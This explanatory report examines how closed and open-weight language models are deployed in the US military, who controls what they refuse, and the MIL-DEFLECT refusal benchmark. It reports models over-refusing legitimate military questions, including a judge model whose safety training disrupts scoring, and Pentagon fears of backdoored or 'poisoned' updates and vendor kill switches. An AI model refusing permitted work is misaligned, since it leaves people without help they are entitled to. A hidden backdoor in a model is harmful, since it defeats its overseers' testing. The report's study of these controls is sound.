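# Closed and Open-Weight Language Models in Military Use: Who Controls What They Refuse, and How Access Controls Change the Threats

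## Language models in armed forces, and what closed and open weights mean

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all run on such models. Armed forces now use them much as other large organisations do, to summarise documents, draft plans, reconcile supply records and fill in travel forms. Military staff also need to ask about weapons, terrorist methods and targets, which few civilian offices do, and the companies that build the models have trained them to refuse many such questions.

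Who can change what a model refuses depends largely on who holds its weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A closed model's weights stay with one or a few organisations, and everybody else can at most send it requests. An open-weight model's maker has put the weights online for anyone to download, whatever uses the licence permits. The company that trains or supplies a model is its vendor, and the defence organisation that runs it for its own people is the operator. A vendor that keeps the weights to itself can change what the model refuses or withdraw the service. An operator with its own copy of an open-weight model can make its own changes and need not fear losing the model, but its opponents can download the same weights.

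### Why a chatbot turns down an analyst's question

An intelligence analyst might ask a chatbot to help rank possible targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes the consumer version of ChatGPT refusing a similar request: "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes against specific enemy combatants." Most people would be content for a member of the public to get that answer, but an analyst who ranks targets as part of the job would have to find another tool.

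To answer the analyst's question, the program turns the words into numbers, combines them with its weights, and calculates a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Even a fairly small model has billions of weights (Mistral Small 3.2, from the French company Mistral, has 24 billion), and nobody could identify a single weight that holds a rule about drones.

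Developers set a model's weights in stages. They first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of military history, but not the habit of answering questions, so it might continue the analyst's request with three more requests in the same style. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of requests with good replies, or scores the model's own replies and adjusts the weights towards the better ones, until it follows instructions. Some of those examples pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) traces safety behaviour to this stage and notes how much effort developers spend on choosing the examples. The model refuses the analyst's question because it resembles the dangerous ones.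 The analyst's rank, clearance and orders make no difference unless somebody includes them in the text, and the model cannot check them.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to answer for reasons of safety or policy, and the tendency to refuse is encoded in the weights. Changing that tendency in the weights requires training or editing the model. Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt an existing model, changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. An armed force might fine-tune a model on its field manuals so that the model uses the right abbreviations and doctrine. Such training does not necessarily make the model more willing to answer. FitzGerald and colleagues found that one of their military-tuned models refused almost as often as the civilian model they had made it from.

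Many services add a second layer called a runtime filter, which is separate software that blocks requests or replies while the model runs. An engineer can change it without changing the weights. If a filter blocks the analyst's question, the screen may stay blank. FitzGerald and colleagues presume that filters caused the blank replies in their tests, and count them separately from refusals because filters are much easier to change or remove than behaviour the model has learned.

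The analyst could also get a deflection, which neither refuses nor answers, such as a few paragraphs on the general principles of targeting or a change of subject. Another possible reply is that the model lacks the information, which may be true. A model's answer rate is the share of test questions that lead to none of these outcomes. It helps an operator to know which one is happening, because a filter calls for a change of settings, a learned refusal for changes to the weights, and missing information for better documents.

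### Five arrangements

Where a model may run depends partly on how secret the information people type into it is. The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much its disclosure could harm national security. Controlled unclassified information ranks below these levels but still needs protection. The Pentagon rates cloud services by "Impact Level", and Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

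The first arrangement is a service that a vendor supplies through a government cloud. The operator's staff send requests over a network and never receive the weights. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, works this way. It opened on 9 December 2025 with only Google's Gemini for Government. In an email reproduced by Joint Base San Antonio, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the portal was already on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, both cleared for Level 5. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but it did not join because the company and the Pentagon fell out over contractual limits on its use.

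The portal has grown quickly. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a release by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), reported more than a million unique users two months after launch. By April 2026 the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force had all made it their preferred system (DefenseScoop, 2026). When the department announced the two new models, it reported 1.7 million users out of a workforce of 3 million. Three weeks later, in September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week. The earlier figures appear to count everybody who had used the portal since it opened, so they can't be read as one trend with the weekly figure. The figures also don't show how many people use the portal regularly for work and how many only tried it once.

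Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes what a vendor and an operator have to do before opening a service such as ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT. Work on it began in February, and OpenAI had expected to deploy it in early July. Engineers had to keep it separate from the commercial product, find computing capacity, and keep track of users and their security conditions. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI does not train its models on what military users type. In background talks, officials on both sides also told Nextgov that they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. The Pentagon has argued elsewhere that it should be able to use AI products as it likes, so an auditor should treat the officials'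 remark as a description of present intentions.

A vendor can run the same kind of service for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments, in which the company runs the safety software, updates the classifiers (programs that label requests or replies as acceptable or not) and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It puts no models on edge devices, which are computers used in the field, such as those in laptops, vehicles and drones. This is OpenAI's own account of the deal. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received the February 2026 agreement, but the text on testing and refining the models was entirely blacked out. More such services are likely. At the end of June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said he was looking at higher classification levels for GenAI.mil,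 and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, names seven companies that already have products at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are above the unclassified range.

In the second arrangement, the vendor or a partner installs a copy of a closed model's weights on a classified network, which may be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet. The vendor's engineers then cannot monitor traffic or replace a filter from their own offices. They need people with clearances on site or the operator's cooperation. It is hard for outsiders to tell this arrangement from the first. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, had partnered to offer services around OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. Under such a partnership, the weights could be held by the developer, by the cloud company or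 on the customer's premises. Anyone approving such a system should ask where the weights are, because "on a classified network" describes only the data and leaves open who can alter the model.

In the third arrangement, the operator does without a vendor by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. OpenAI keeps the models behind ChatGPT closed but has also published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. Google likewise keeps Gemini closed and publishes an open-weight family called Gemma. No outside company sees the requests or can switch the model off. The operator takes on whatever the vendor would otherwise have done, including any filtering, and has to find out for itself when a better version is released.

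Military contractors were early to try gpt-oss. EdgeRunner AI, the American company that employs all twenty of the refusal study's authors, tested both sizes on military questions and used the larger one to write some of those questions. It also trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites to make a product, EdgeRunner 20B. This is an example of the fourth arrangement, a contractor's closed model built on open weights. A second model, EdgeRunner Medium, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2. The company's software can run such a model on the user's own device and look up passages in documents the user selects, so the analyst could ask the drone question on a laptop with no network connection.

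The fifth arrangement is a published military model, which somebody has tuned for military work and released for anyone to download. The release is the only technical difference from the fourth arrangement. Allied forces and outside researchers could inspect and use the model without asking, but so could everyone else, and the publisher could not recall the copies. EdgeRunner has not gone this far. FitzGerald and colleagues offer to share a test set for measuring refusals, but they keep their test sets on knowledge of military doctrine private for national security reasons, and they argue for closed military models.

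### Two things that can be closed

The word "closed" is ambiguous when applied to military models. EdgeRunner, for example, treats EdgeRunner 20B as a military model and sets it apart from the public models in its study, but the base model, gpt-oss-20b, is public and anyone can study it. A contractor who offers "a closed military model" may therefore mean that the whole lineage is private, or only that the last stage of training is. Whether a model is closed has to be answered separately for the base model and the tuned model made from it.

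| Arrangement | Weights of the base model | Weights of the version in use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service in a government cloud | Closed | Closed, on servers that the vendor or its cloud partner runs |
| Vendor weights on a classified network | Closed | Closed, with a copy inside the operator's network |
| Open-weight model run by the operator | Open | The public file, or a private version that the operator has tuned |
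| Contractor's closed model on open weights | Open | Closed, with the contractor and perhaps on customers' devices |
| Published military model | Usually open | Open |

A developer can hardly keep a base model closed while publishing a tuned version of it. The full tuned weights are the base model's weights with somewhat changed values, so publishing them gives away most of the base model.

Vendors of closed models can also make tuned versions, and the customer may know little about them. A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept mentions "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security and having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says that the phrase is in no active contract with the company. If both are right, the document is evidence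 of what the department wanted but not of anything OpenAI delivered. Such a product is still feasible, since a vendor could keep both the base and tuned versions closed and set the refusals differently for one customer. An operator could then have fewer refusals without holding the weights, for as long as the vendor agreed.

### What a threat model is

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which states what they want to protect, from whom, and what access and skill they assume the attacker has. The checks on ChatGPT Mil imply that the thing to protect is controlled unclassified information. The National Security Agency considers both an intruder breaking into the environment and the model breaking out of it.

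How an enemy could steal a model's weights or read an analyst's questions depends on where the model runs and whether its weights are published. If the analyst asks about drone targets through a cloud service, someone who wants to read the exchange has to break into the cloud, the network leading to it, or the account of a person with access. Stealing the weights would be a separate attack on a different target, and probably a harder one. If the analyst uses a contractor's model on a laptop in a vehicle, there may be no network to attack, but an enemy soldier who captures the laptop could get both the tuned weights and a record of the questions, with as much time as he likes to break the disk encryption. If the model is published, he could have downloaded the weights months earlier and practised on them, but he would still need the laptop to find out what the analyst had asked.

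## Who can change what the model refuses

A threat model deals mostly with outsiders, but the vendor and the operator can also change how the analyst's chatbot behaves. If the vendor tightens a filter without notice, the chatbot may refuse questions it used to answer, and nobody on the analyst's side will know why. To avoid such surprises, an operator should list the controls before it signs a contract and establish who can change each one, how fast, and whether the other party would notice.

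The entry "the vendor" is too vague when a cloud company runs the servers and a contractor supplies the software around the model. A useful entry for a filter might read: "The vendor's safety team can change this within an hour, without our approval, and emails us the next working day." The operator can then decide whether to accept that. Demonstrations are better evidence than assurances. For example, if a vendor claims it can't read requests, its engineers can show the operator what appears on their screens while somebody types one.

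### Eight layers of control

Training is the slowest layer to change, because the model's maker usually needs weeks or months to produce a new version with different refusals. The customer can find out what a version refuses only by prompting it. A maker may also train several versions that refuse different things. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic already had a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security users. The company worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but an operator would do better to write the exact version into its list at the start.

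Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has objected to this layer in particular. In a CNBC interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution, the document of principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. This describes training fairly, but it applies to every vendor, including the makers of open-weight models, who also chose what their models would refuse.

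Anyone who has a trained model's weights and knows how to fine-tune or edit them can change what the model refuses, often within hours or days. A vendor that hosts the model could do this without telling its customers, who would see only that the answers had changed. An operator with its own copy can detect changes by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the whole file that differ if even one weight has changed. The maker of an open-weight model has no way of knowing what people do to their copies.

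The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software adds to the start of every conversation. An operator could use it to tell the model that its users are cleared intelligence analysts, and a vendor could use it to forbid a subject. Changing it takes minutes. Users normally can't see it, and in a hosted service the vendor and the operator may each have written a part that the other has never read.

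A runtime filter is about as quick to change. On a hosted service, the vendor usually runs the filter and can tighten or loosen it during the working day. Users notice when a request is blocked but can't see which rule changed, or when. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards of this kind that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot affect the reply.

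The operator normally controls account permissions, which determine who can log in, which models they can use and which documents the model can search. An administrator can shut out one person in a minute. That person will notice straight away, but the vendor probably won't. On a hosted service, the vendor may also be able to suspend accounts.

Monitoring determines who could find out about a request afterwards, but it does not stop the request. Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. An operator should ask where any such log is stored and who can read it, because a record of what analysts ask is itself sensitive.

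An update replaces some or all of the model, and the new version may refuse requests that the old one answered. A hosting vendor can make the switch in an evening, and the operator may find out from its own users. On the systems that run Claude Gov, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, so the operator knows about the change in advance and can presumably reject it.

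The last layer is withdrawal of the service. A vendor can end a hosted service almost at once, and a government with authority over the vendor can force it to, even when the customer and vendor are on excellent terms. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led the company to deactivate two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Google and other technology companies asked the administration to lift the ban, complaining in a letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official insists that the episode had nothing to do with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

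The table shows who can usually change each layer and roughly how long a change takes. "Host" means the cloud company or contractor whose servers run the model. Contracts can assign any of these controls to a different party, so an operator should fill in its own copy of the table.

| Layer and usual time to change it | Vendor-hosted service | Vendor weights on a classified network | Open-weight model run by the operator | Contractor's closed model on open weights | Published military model |
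|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (weeks or months) | Vendor | Vendor | Maker, before release | Maker of the base model, then contractor | Maker of the base model, then publisher |
| Later changes to the weights (hours or days) | Vendor | Vendor, by supplying a new model; operator only with access to the file and permission | Operator | Contractor | Anyone with a copy |
| Standing instructions (minutes) | Vendor and operator | Operator or host | Operator | Contractor and operator | Anyone who runs a copy |
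| Runtime filters (minutes or hours) | Vendor | Operator or host | Operator | Contractor, or operator if the software allows | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Account permissions (minutes) | Operator; vendor may suspend | Operator | Operator | Operator | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Monitoring (hours) | Vendor and operator | Operator or host | Operator | Operator; contractor only if it receives the logs | Anyone who runs a copy |
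| Updates (an evening to months) | Vendor | Vendor supplies, operator approves | Operator | Contractor supplies, operator installs | Publisher releases, each user decides |
| Withdrawal (minutes to months) | Vendor, host or operator | Operator or host; vendor can only stop supplying new versions | Operator | Operator; contractor only if the software needs its permission to run | Each user, for that user's copy |

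The entries in the contractor's column depend heavily on how the product works offline. A contractor cannot remotely change a filter on a laptop that never connects to a network, so somebody has to carry each update to it. If the software checks a licence online, the contractor may be able to stop it from starting. That ability belongs on the list even if the contractor does not intend to use it.

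### One request through three arrangements

Suppose an analyst has phone records from a foreign port and asks the model to list the fifty people most worth watching. Some of the numbers belong to Americans. Whether the request is acceptable depends on things the model cannot check, such as the legal authority for collecting the records and how the analyst will use the list.

The analyst first needs an account on OpenAI's classified cloud service. OpenAI states that its agreement does not cover the department's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, so an analyst there should not have one. For an analyst elsewhere in the department, OpenAI's classifiers would then screen the request. The agreement rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, and a classifier might block the request because of the American numbers. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because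 of its training, or a classifier may block the reply. OpenAI's cleared staff might notice the exchange later and tighten the classifiers, and the company could end the contract if it believed the Pentagon had broken the terms. If a classifier blocked the request by mistake, the analyst's office would have to persuade OpenAI to change the classifier.

On a system running Claude Gov, the operator again decides who has an account. The monitor would record a risk score, but it could not block the request, and Anthropic would never see the score. The model might still refuse, but if it answered, Anthropic would not know, even if the request broke the usage policy. As of January 2026, that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, so analyzing fifty names from a mixed file could be allowed or prohibited. The U.S. District Court for the Northern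 District of California described the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Michael told the court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. The analyst's superior might feel obliged to make such a call, but the software would not require it.

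If the operator has downloaded gpt-oss-120b and runs it on its own machines, everyone who could stop the request works for the operator. An administrator could remove the analyst's account or install a filter. A military lawyer or a supervisor could intervene if the operator had given them the authority and kept logs. The model itself might refuse, since OpenAI trained it before release to decline some requests, but the operator can change what it refuses. OpenAI would not learn of the request.

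### Whether closed weights leave control with the vendor

A vendor that hosts its own closed-weight model largely controls what the model refuses. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that Google and the maker of Grok had removed some restrictions from their models for the Pentagon. OpenAI was offering GenAI.mil the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, and the model could still refuse some prompts. Vendors on the same portal could thus make different choices. The Pentagon could bargain with each vendor, but it could not change their models itself.

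The claim is weaker when the weights sit on a classified network, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced unusually detailed evidence on this. After the two sides failed to agree on terms of use, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. In a memo dated 2 March 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also described a risk of "drift", in which the model got worse as the company introduced new data, and warned that the department would be operating a black box with possible hidden biases or backdoors. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

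Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, stated in a sworn declaration that the company provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and has no further role in deploying it. He said that Anthropic's staff cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the prompts, and that the model stays exactly as it was on delivery. He added that Anthropic cannot patch a model as a software company would patch a program, and has to train a new one to replace it completely. The company's lawyers made the same case to the federal appeals court in Washington in April, telling the judges that Anthropic had no access to Claude after deployment and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

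Ramasamy's employer had an interest in the outcome. But the government runs the networks in question and had ample opportunity to contradict him, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it had not. A week after his first declaration, Michael filed a second in which he dropped the claim about interference during operations and discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". It is reasonable to treat the point as settled for Claude Gov as the Pentagon ran it in early 2026. The finding covers Anthropic's access but not what the hosts could do, so an operator should list the hosts separately.

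The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by secretly changing its behaviour before delivery. Anthropic pointed to the tests that each new model must pass. The Pentagon and the cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its replies with those from earlier models and from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The court observed that the government had not explained why the tests would miss a problem.

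Such tests can cover only a sample of prompts, so a model that misbehaves in rare circumstances could pass them all. The court accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and treated this as a reason not to single out Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September because it considered balancing the risks of new technology to be the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Whatever the courts finally decide, an operator worried about a poisoned update can keep the version it has already tested, though it would miss later improvements.

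Installing Claude on classified systems gave the Pentagon only partial control over what the model refuses. The department and its hosts could control the accounts, the standing instructions and any filters they added. The refusals Claude had learned in training stayed in place until Anthropic supplied a new model. An operator could in principle fine-tune the copy on its own network, but it would need access to the model file, which a vendor may encrypt, and permission under the contract. Without both, neither the operator nor the vendor can quickly change what the running model has learned to refuse.

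The Pentagon, not Anthropic, moved to end the military's use of Claude. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to help with a smooth transition to another provider. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* had estimated that this would probably take at least three months. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and review how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude. An operator in this arrangement can keep using the model for a period after losing its vendor, which gives it time to prepare a replacement.

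### OpenAI's design for classified systems

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic. The agreement's cloud-only design gives OpenAI several controls that Anthropic did not have. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards around the models, and does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It runs the classifiers itself, which is meant to let it check that the Pentagon is not using the models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its cleared staff include safety researchers as well as engineers who work alongside government personnel. To check how the models are used, these staff presumably need to see some of the traffic or at least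 the classifiers' results.

OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than the approach of other companies, which it accuses of relying mainly on usage policies. The record on Claude Gov supports the technical part of that argument, because Anthropic could neither see nor prevent breaches of its policy. But the features that would let OpenAI enforce its limits would also let it interfere with operations. By updating a classifier on a running service, it could block a whole category of requests in the middle of an operation, which is close to what Michael feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon accepted that possibility from OpenAI within days of accusing Anthropic of posing it. Its lawyers eventually justified the distinction by arguing that the department could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

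OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on an edge device. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. It is less persuasive for a weapon with a reliable connection, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates over the network. Preventing that use would depend on the classifiers, the contract and OpenAI's staff, and the location of the weights would make little difference.

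The contract language OpenAI has published lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and sets limits on surveillance and weapons. It does not state how quickly OpenAI may change a classifier, whether OpenAI has to warn the operator, or who prevails when a classifier blocks a lawful request, such as a properly authorised search of the port's phone records. Part of the design was also still only planned when OpenAI announced it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Anyone approving the finished service should compare it with the announcement, starting with who can log in and change a classifier.

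## Measuring how often a model refuses military questions

To find out whether a vendor's update has made a chatbot refuse more often, an operator needs to compare its refusal rates on the same questions before and after the update. The draft contract called for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, but The Intercept found nothing in the paperwork about which kinds of request the models should seldom refuse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A vendor could also have claimed to meet the requirement with a model that fills in every travel form but refuses every question about explosives.

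In February 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner published MIL-DEFLECT, a set of tests they believe is the first to measure how often models refuse military questions. They ran it on 31 public models and three military ones: EdgeRunner 20B, EdgeRunner Medium, and a copy of EdgeRunner 20B that they had edited to refuse less.

### Three sets of questions

US Army veterans wrote the first set of 221 questions without AI. The main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The company asked for questions that soldiers often ask and that a model might consider unsafe. This set is the most trustworthy, and the scores below come from it unless stated otherwise.

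The second set has 1,047 questions, which the researchers generated by prompting gpt-oss-120b on 62 subjects, from nuclear strategy to budgets. They removed near-duplicates and had the same model filter out questions about illegal activities. They describe the questions as simplistic and often unrealistic. Some have no answer, such as one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare suite that never names the carrier. A good model should reply that it lacks the information, and a model that answers has probably made something up. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma in the study, answered 58.4% of this set, more than nearly every larger model, but some of those answers may be made up.

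The researchers describe the questions in this set as legitimate, but they prompted gpt-oss-120b to write requests that a well-behaved assistant "should *refuse* to answer", for instance because they seek classified details. The filter may have removed some of these. Refusing the rest could be right, so a higher answer rate on this set is not clearly better. This is also the only set the company has released publicly.

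For the third set, three other models wrote and rated variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the best 1,500. Scores on this set and the veterans' set had correlations above 0.9, but every model answered more of the variations. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2% of the veterans' questions and 15.9% of the variations, while DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% and 86.7%. An operator could use such a set to rank models cheaply, but should not use the same pass mark for both sets.

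### How a reply gets its score

The scoring software first searches each reply for about sixty words and phrases, such as "i can't" and "my guidelines". If it finds one, a second model, called the judge, classifies the reply as a refusal, a deflection, a lack of information or an answer. If it finds none, the reply counts as an answer. Blank replies go into their own category.

The list includes ordinary words like "safe" and "never", so many full answers also go to the judge, which can still count them as answers. Deflections are harder to catch, because a few vague paragraphs on general principles may contain none of the listed words, and the software will then count them as an answer. The published answer rates could be somewhat too high as a result. The list may also become less reliable as models change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found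 that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, while newer models vary the wording more and give reasons.

FitzGerald and colleagues tried dropping the list and sending every reply to the judge. The judge often marked complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent content triggered its own safety training and it lost track of the task. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused to label some replies. An operator that scores thousands of replies automatically should count such failures separately, because they come from the judge, not the model under test.

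To check whether the choice of judge mattered, the EdgeRunner team had three judges label the same replies. Each pair agreed on 98.6% to 99.4% of them. This shows the judges are interchangeable, but all three could be making the same mistakes. High agreement is also easier to reach when most replies are blunt refusals. The team checked replies by hand while developing the method, but left measuring the judges against a set of human labels to future work.

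### What the models answered

The table gives results in per cent for twelve of the 34 models on the veterans' questions. It omits replies in which the model lacked the information. These never exceeded 0.6% for any of the twelve.

| Model | Weights | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Contractor's, built on open weights | 63.7 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
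| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | Closed | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 48.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 42.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 56.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | Closed | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| MiniMax M2 | Open | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
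| EdgeRunner 20B | Contractor's, built on open weights | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | Closed | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

Whether a model's weights are open or closed does not predict how often it refuses. Both kinds of model appear near each end of the table. Among the 31 public models, the fourteen open-weight ones answered an average of 31% of the questions and the seventeen closed ones 24%, a gap that the variation within each group could easily produce. The developer is a better predictor. Google's three open-weight Gemma models answered between 38% and 48%, and its three closed Gemini models between 38% and 42%. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models answered about 3%, and its four closed models between 1.5% and 12.5%. Choosing gpt-oss will therefore not give an operator fewer refusals unless it changes the weights.

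A model's settings can affect how often it refuses as much as which developer made it. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with reasoning off and 16.6% with reasoning on, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it replies. An administrator who turns reasoning on to get better plans might therefore leave analysts with far fewer answers.

The researchers presume that filters caused the blank replies, which made up 12.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses. If so, without the filters the model would answer between 46.6% and 59.4% of the questions, depending on how many of the blocked ones it would have refused anyway.

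Military training barely changed how often gpt-oss-20b refused questions. It refused 97.0% before training and 96.7% after, a difference of less than one question in 221. Yet the company had earlier claimed that the trained model, EdgeRunner 20B, matched GPT-5 on military tasks, so a model can evidently learn a great deal about a subject and still refuse to discuss it. EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% of the questions, but this doesn't show that military training reduced refusals more in that model. The researchers published no score for the Mistral model they built it from, which may have answered just as many before the training.

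### How much the scores could be off

A different 221 questions from the same veterans would have given somewhat different scores. The usual 95% margin for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share answered and n is the number of questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%, which gives a margin of about 6 points either way, so its answer rate on questions of this kind is probably between 60% and 73%. For gpt-oss-20b, a version of the formula suited to small percentages gives a range of about 1% to 6%.

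The percentages are more finely graded than one reply per question would allow, so the researchers evidently asked each question more than once. Repetition makes the result for each question more stable, but it adds no new questions, so the margin of error stays close to 6 points.

The margin of error on the difference between two models in the upper half of the table is about 9 points, larger than the margin on either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. The 3-point gap between DeepSeek R1 and EdgeRunner Medium is therefore no reason to prefer either, but the 62-point gap between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 is far too large to be due to chance. Someone with the question-by-question results could compare two models more precisely, because both were given the same questions.

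### What the answer rate leaves out

The margin of error does not measure how often soldiers would meet a refusal at work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. If 2% of requests at a headquarters resembled theirs, a model that refused 97% of those and none of the others would refuse about 2% of all requests. That could still be serious if the refused requests came from the analysts who most need help.

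A second military test shows how much refusal rates depend on the choice of questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violence. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, nine, or 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini refused none, although it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1, which refused least often among the public models in EdgeRunner's test, had the second most refusals here, with seven. Some of those seven may have been badly formatted answers, since Johns and colleagues counted any reply that did not correspond to option A, B or C as a refusal. Even so, a model's score on one of these tests does not predict its score on the other.

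ARMOR 2025 also measures whether answers are correct, which MIL-DEFLECT does not. Mistral 7B refused no questions in ARMOR 2025 but got about 19% wrong, while GPT-4o got less than 5% wrong. MIL-DEFLECT would score a confident mistake about when soldiers may open fire the same as a correct answer, and would score a refusal worse than either. For an analyst, the mistake may be more dangerous than the refusal, which at least prompts the analyst to look elsewhere.

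Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but don't resemble most real work. OpenAI's HealthBench, developed with help from 262 physicians, tests models in medical conversations. It inspired a pilot called MilBench, according to the US Army War College's *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*. Some mistakes appear only when a model has to make decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses military simulations to look for legal and moral risks, and concludes that choosing a model means choosing which of those risks to accept.

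MIL-DEFLECT also lacks a matching set of requests that a model should refuse. A model that never refuses anything would score 100%, even if it would help a soldier cover up the killing of prisoners. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military models should never refuse legitimate military questions but should keep many other safety behaviours. Their tests can show progress only towards the first goal.

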